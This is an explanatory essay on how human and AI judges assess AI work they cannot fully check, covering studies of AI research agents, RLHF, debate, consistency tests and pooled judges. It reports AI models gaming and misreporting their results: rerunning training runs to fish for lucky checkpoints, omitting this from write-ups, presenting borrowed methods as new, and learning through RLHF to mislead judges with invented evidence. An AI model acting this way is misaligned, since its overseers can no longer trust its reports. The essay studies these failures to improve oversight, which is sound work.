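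In a few cases, the researchers carrying out an idea removed what had made it attractive. One AI proposal had excited reviewers with a plan to have native speakers of several languages rate the model's answers. The researcher who carried it out used an LLM judge instead to save time and money, and reviewers then criticised the lack of human ratings. Si and colleagues found six such changes, all to AI ideas, but excluding those ideas did not alter the main result.

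The drop in novelty ratings is odd, because testing an idea doesn't make it less original. Disappointing results may have lowered the second group of reviewers' opinion of everything else, or the full paper may have made the method's similarity to earlier work more obvious. These reviewers had measurements to base their ratings on, but the ratings are still expert opinions and not an independent check.

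These AI ideas came from a system more than two years old, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can propose. The finding about judges will probably hold up longer. In most cases, ratings before the experiments were only weakly related to ratings after them, so experts choosing ideas to fund from the proposals alone would often have chosen badly.

### Graders who had already answered the question

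Finished research is easier to judge than a proposal, particularly for someone who has worked on the same question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI system the research questions from two papers that were not yet public. One paper was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from a model's usual data. The system, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 worth of model use for each question, plus computing time for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the system's two papers as they would submissions to a leading AI conference.

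They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One author called the choice of experiments "bizarre". The other objected that the system had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal could work. Both authors found the writing so dense that they struggled to tell what mattered. But they were impressed that the system had reviewed the literature and run hundreds of hours of experiments without trouble.

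AI reviewers had already pointed out many of the same faults while the system was still working. They listed the serious ones, such as hand-picked test data, alongside many minor ones, and the system responded mostly by adding caveats. The human experts added a judgement of which faults were fatal. It is unclear how accurate the AI reviewers were, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

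Ordinary peer review is much less dependable than this. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which the AI conference NeurIPS had separate committees assess the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and publicise only the ones that get in.

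The original authors had their own biases. They knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred the approach they had taken. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers were plainly poor, and the detailed criticisms support this. A second system, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways on one of the questions. But two papers are a very small sample. The bias would matter far more if an AI system found a better answer than the authors had, because they would have spent months on the weaker one.

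### Gains that shrank when someone measured them

Epoch AI ran a similar test with a measurable result. It asked AI models to invent a better way of training a language model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their methods with a recent human invention, unknown to the models, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each AI model had 3,000 hours of specialised processor time and no internet access.

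On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but its method made training much slower. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after accounting for the slowdown and counting only the part of the method that fell within the rules. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

The models' own write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest ones. Suppose a method has no effect, but scores vary by about one point from run to run by chance. The best of ten runs will then be about 1.5 points above average, which looks like progress to anyone who doesn't know about the other nine. In its working notes, Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own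 at all.

Both write-ups also presented borrowed methods as new. Owen and Bye say the write-ups were not directly untrue, but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human invention, which it had probably seen during training. It did not mention where the method came from.

Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant cheating of this kind in their system's logs. The system had dropped its more marketable claims when experiments failed to support them. The difference may come from the models or from the task. Epoch AI asked for a higher score on a set measure, which makes exploiting lucky runs more rewarding.

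### Which faults a reader can catch

Experts reliably catch a fault by reading when the document contains the evidence for it. GDPval's graders noticed missing files and ignored instructions because they had the request in front of them. The author who objected that a paper drew a general conclusion from a few failed signals could see both the experiments and the conclusion in that paper.

Readers can't detect some faults from the document alone. They can't tell from a proposal that a plausible method won't work. Sol's write-up left out training runs, which Epoch AI found by examining the models' records and comparing performance under equal conditions. Similarly, Kirgis and colleagues learned from the logs that one system had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

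Professional work can contain both faults that experts notice easily and faults that they tend to miss. A lawyer reading a contract will probably notice a clause that contradicts the client's instructions, but may miss an ambiguity until the other side exploits it in a dispute years later. An accountant can spot a wrong total more easily than a missing invoice. If developers train AI systems to satisfy readers, the visible faults are likely to disappear faster than the hidden ones, and experts' ratings will then rise faster than the quality of the work.

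Waiting for outcomes is less helpful in law than in medicine. Yang and colleagues point out that a strong brief can lose because the facts are bad, and a weak one can win because the law clearly favours its side. Some claims in other professional work can be checked more directly against later events. A retail executive who worked on GDPval said its tasks included revenue forecasts like those in the executive's own job. For forecasts about real companies, researchers could record which forecast the graders preferred, wait a year, and see which was closer to the actual revenue.

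## What helps a judge assess work beyond their own ability?

Researchers have tried to help judges notice faults they would otherwise miss by giving them AI assistants, staging debates between models, testing models for contradictions and pooling many judges' verdicts. The most promising results come from showing the judge a specific objection from a critic who is better at the task, but the judge still has to check it.

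### How training on approval can mislead judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on people's approval makes its wrong answers more convincing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings, train a reward model to predict them, and then train the main model to produce work that the reward model scores highly.

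In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote short programs, and students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked. The judges saw work from before and after the training without knowing which was which.

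| Task and source of the reward | Wrong work that judges accepted, before and after training | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 41% → 65% | 43% → 59% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 47% → 70% | 41% → 48% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 30% → 48% | 31% → 46% |

After the training, judges approved the work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the work was correct hardly more often. In the first row, judges were less accurate than random guessing.

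The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and ran more tests on them, so they had not become careless. But the training had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, and judges also wrote simple tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 27% of the official tests, against 58% for the original model's, yet it passed every test the judges wrote. On the questions, both versions made up evidence, but the original model's was sometimes nonsensical, while the trained model's included plausible statistics.

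*Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating, but the model also used more misleading language, such as vague hedges and true statements that leave a false impression.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code behind Wen and colleagues' results. The code cut the passages so short that, by their estimate, the model could not have worked out the answer to about 87% of the questions. The reward model never saw the passages, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text and made other changes, including using a newer main model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. But they reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human judgements.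 Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was part of the design, because real judges don't see everything either.

The criticism makes the experiment weak evidence about ordinary training, where developers would try to avoid such faults. The criticism matters less for work beyond the judges' ability, because a judge who can't follow an argument is in much the same position as a reward model that wasn't given the passage. But the comparison is imperfect, because Wen and colleagues' model usually lacked the information it needed to answer correctly, whereas a system better than its judges could often earn their approval by giving the correct answer.

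Wen and colleagues also trained a model on whether its work was actually correct, and that model's mistakes misled judges far less often. When developers have an independent check, such as a proof checker, using it in training is probably the best way to help the judges.

### Teachers who left a mark too low

Judges can also go wrong on work they are able to assess. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the student's five answers were right, so teachers could work out the fair mark in seconds. Some teachers saw an exercise that deserved 8, and others one that deserved 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI system had given the mark.

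When the mark was three points too low, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.38 points from the fair mark on average, while those who thought it came from an AI system ended up 1.58 points away. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased this distance by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too high, the label made no significant difference.

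Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers deferred to the harsh AI mark because they saw the system as competent. The evidence for this is weak, because teachers rated the grader's ability only after choosing their own mark, and they rated the AI system as less able than the colleague whether the mark was harsh or lenient.

The suggested mark probably mattered more than the label. Even when the mark came from a colleague, teachers corrected only about half of an obvious three-point error. No group graded the exercise without a suggested mark, so some of the error teachers left uncorrected may reflect their own views of what the work deserved. Having judges record a grade before they see anyone else's is still a sensible precaution. Hiding the source of a mark should also help. It is easier than hiding who produced the work, since graders can sometimes recognise an AI model by its style.

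### Help from an AI assistant

An AI assistant can give a judge facts and arguments that the judge lacks. In a 2022 experiment, Samuel Bowman and colleagues had people answer hard multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model. People using the model did better than either the model alone or people without it.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations. On questions from the MMLU exam, people who got the right answer sent fewer messages than those who got it wrong (4.5 on average against 5.6), and people who sent none did best. Recchia and colleagues think people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. The message counts alone don't prove this, because people may have talked longer about harder questions.

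Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right 70% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the rest, the combined score is 30 + 0.7 × 70 = 79%. That is nine points higher than the model's score alone, and nobody has to examine the model's reasoning. With a model that is right 98% of the time, the same strategy gains only 0.6 points. It gains nothing if the model correctly answers every question the person knows, as when the model's knowledge has overtaken the judge's.

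Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with questions that participants were unlikely to know. In the first, 192 people discussed questions with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but people who consulted it were right only 69%. A group that also saw arguments for both possible answers reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions for what to look up. Participants with the suggestions were right on 73% of the questions, and those without were right on 74%. GPT-4 was right on 75%, so after about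 16 hours of research each, participants did no better than if they had accepted all of GPT-4's answers.

Their research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones, although they moved further towards the correct ones. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model, which is weak evidence when the person searching doesn't know where to look. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, specialists thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A lawyer would presumably have found more of the legal errors, so the results may understate how well expert judges would do.

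In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried assistance on a wider range of tasks, from reading long stories to detecting deception. On 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini was right 69% of the time and a majority vote of ordinary people 50%. People were right where the model was wrong on only about 9% of questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached about 78%. The best rule the researchers found, which relied on stated confidence, gained 0.4 percentage points, or about four questions.

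They also took 122 questions the model was especially unsure about and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the model alone, a difference of less than one question. People improved by 17.4 points on questions the model answered correctly, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, a gain that could be due to chance. The assistance mostly led people to adopt the model's correct answers, and there is little sign that it helped them catch its mistakes.

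In another form of assistance, a model split each question into smaller ones, and people answered only those on which the model was uncertain. This raised accuracy on questions about long stories by 25 points, though on a small sample. It failed for detecting deception. For a conversation about gardening, the model produced smaller questions about gardening, and people were never asked whether the AI system in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

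Experts can also trust an assistant too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. A general warning to be more sceptical of AI would therefore help some judges but make others' assessments worse.

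### Debate between two models

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. The method depends on a false argument having a weak point that the opposing model can show the judge. The judge then needs to settle only that point, much as Marro and colleagues have people rule on single alleged errors.

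Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer. In many studies, the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who trusts it will be right only half the time, which makes debate look better. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it would have given anyway, which makes it harder for debate to beat. Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published test in which human judges of a leading AI model had done better with any such method than with open consultancy.

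In studies from 2023 and 2024, debate beat consultancy when human judges had to answer questions about a story they could not read. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) says that the advantage shrinks when judges can see the story. Some of the benefit therefore probably came from debaters quoting passages the judges lacked, which would not help a judge who has all the evidence but can't understand it.

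*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single AI adviser lowered it by 1.3%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes an experiment designed so that judges would not already know the answers. Debate raised their accuracy from 41% to 58%. On related topics, the rise from 51% to 58% was not statistically significant. With weaker AI models as judges, the effects of debate ranged from significant gains to losses.

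Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps such judges. One model attempted a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a second copy of it acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree. Both then argued for two rounds, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The researchers compared debate with open consultancy and scored the judges against known correct answers. They used a version of F1 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge that accepted everything would score badly. They also reviewed samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the solution for itself.

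| Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate, in points | Correct verdicts the judge had checked, consultancy | Same, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on instructions | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
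| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, if the critic gave an input on which a program would fail, the judge worked through it. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion without checking it. Because both conditions failed in the same two pairings, the experiment can't show whether the critic's greater ability or the judge's checking matters more.

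Judges in the successful pairings improved mainly by rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have accepted. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and removing the later arguments changed almost nothing. A developer could therefore ask for a single independent critique instead of running a full debate. Elasky and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critiques sometimes described problems that didn't exist.

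After seeing the critique, the successful judges scored within three points of the critic. This is a large improvement for a weak judge, but it suggests that the judge will seldom catch what the critic misses. Copies of the same model wrote the solution and the critique, so they probably shared many errors, and most of the critic's mistakes were approvals of wrong solutions. The experiment also did not include a critic trained to win debates. Such a critic might learn to persuade the judge the way Wen and colleagues' model did.

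### Testing for contradictions

A judge who can't tell whether an answer is right may still notice that two answers can't both be right. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed testing AI systems this way in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). In chess, once neither side can castle, a position and its left-right mirror image are equally good for White. A program that rates them differently is wrong about at least one, even if no one knows the right rating.

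The size of the contradiction gives a minimum for the error. If the program puts White's chance of winning at 70% in one position and 40% in its mirror image, at least one estimate must be off by 15 points or more.

The same method works wherever people know how two answers should be related. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr also applied it to forecasts and legal decisions. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would improve and then get worse, which a record can't do. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a crime to the defendant's history.

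A test like this could have revealed a fault in Wen and colleagues' question-answering model. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, each resulting model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Suppose a tester asks such a model every question twice, swapping the two answers the second time. If the model says A 98% of the time in each order, it says A both times for at least 96% of the questions, and one of those two replies is always wrong. The tester can therefore work out, without reading any of the passages, that at least 48% of all the replies are wrong.

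Passing the test proves much less. A chess program that only counts pieces always gives a position and its mirror image the same value, and so does one that calls every position a draw. Programmers can also make any chess program pass by having it evaluate both versions and report the average. The program above would then report 55% for both positions even if White's true chance were 90%, and the test would no longer detect this large error.

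A program is less likely to pass several different tests by accident than just one. For example, a position's value should stay the same after the best move. The piece-counting program fails this test whenever it recommends a capture, because the count changes. But a program can satisfy every relation that testers think of and still judge positions by the wrong features. The essay judge Cleo was similarly consistent but always rewarded length.

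### Pooling judges and weighting them by confidence

Several judges together may be able to assess work that none of them could assess reliably alone. In Xu, Dahmani and colleagues' study, people without assistance answered 43.5% of the questions correctly individually and 49.9% by majority vote. Voting raised accuracy from 51.5% to 61.1% on questions about long stories, but accuracy stayed at 73.3% on one of the deception tests.

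A simple vote ignores how sure each judge is. Suppose one lawyer is 90% sure that a contract is enforceable, and two others are each 60% sure that it isn't. A majority vote gives "not enforceable". But suppose also that the lawyers' confidence is accurate, their evidence is independent, and both answers were equally likely to begin with. The correct way to combine their opinions is then to multiply the odds. The first lawyer's odds are 9 to 1 in favour. The others' are each 1.5 to 1 against, which makes 2.25 to 1 together:

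9 / 2.25 = 4

The contract is therefore enforceable with odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%.

This depends heavily on whether the stated confidence is accurate. If the first lawyer is as overconfident as people typically are, and is right only 70% of the time when 90% sure, the odds in favour are 2.3 to 1, and the combined result is almost even. Researchers can correct for overconfidence by recording how often each judge has been right at each level of confidence, but this requires questions with known answers. A correction based on ordinary work may also fail on work beyond the judges' ability.

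Independence is often harder to achieve. Suppose a radiologist and an AI system each put the chance of disease at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If they started from even odds and relied on separate evidence, the combined odds are 16 to 1, or 94%. If both relied on the same shadow in the same way, the chance is still 80%. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists treated the AI predictions as independent of what they already knew, so they could easily count the same evidence twice.

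Confidence is sometimes a useful guide to accuracy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, judges who were highly confident after a debate were more often right. But after Wen and colleagues' training, more readers accepted wrong answers with 100% confidence. Recchia and colleagues' participants also became surer of wrong answers as they did more research. Giving these judges more weight would have made the pooled verdict worse.

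Weighting by confidence is particularly risky when judges share a misconception, because people who hold one rarely feel unsure. If most judges are sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia and a few hesitantly suggest Canberra, weighting by confidence increases the wrong answer's majority. A discussion like the retina specialists' would at least let the minority explain their reasons.
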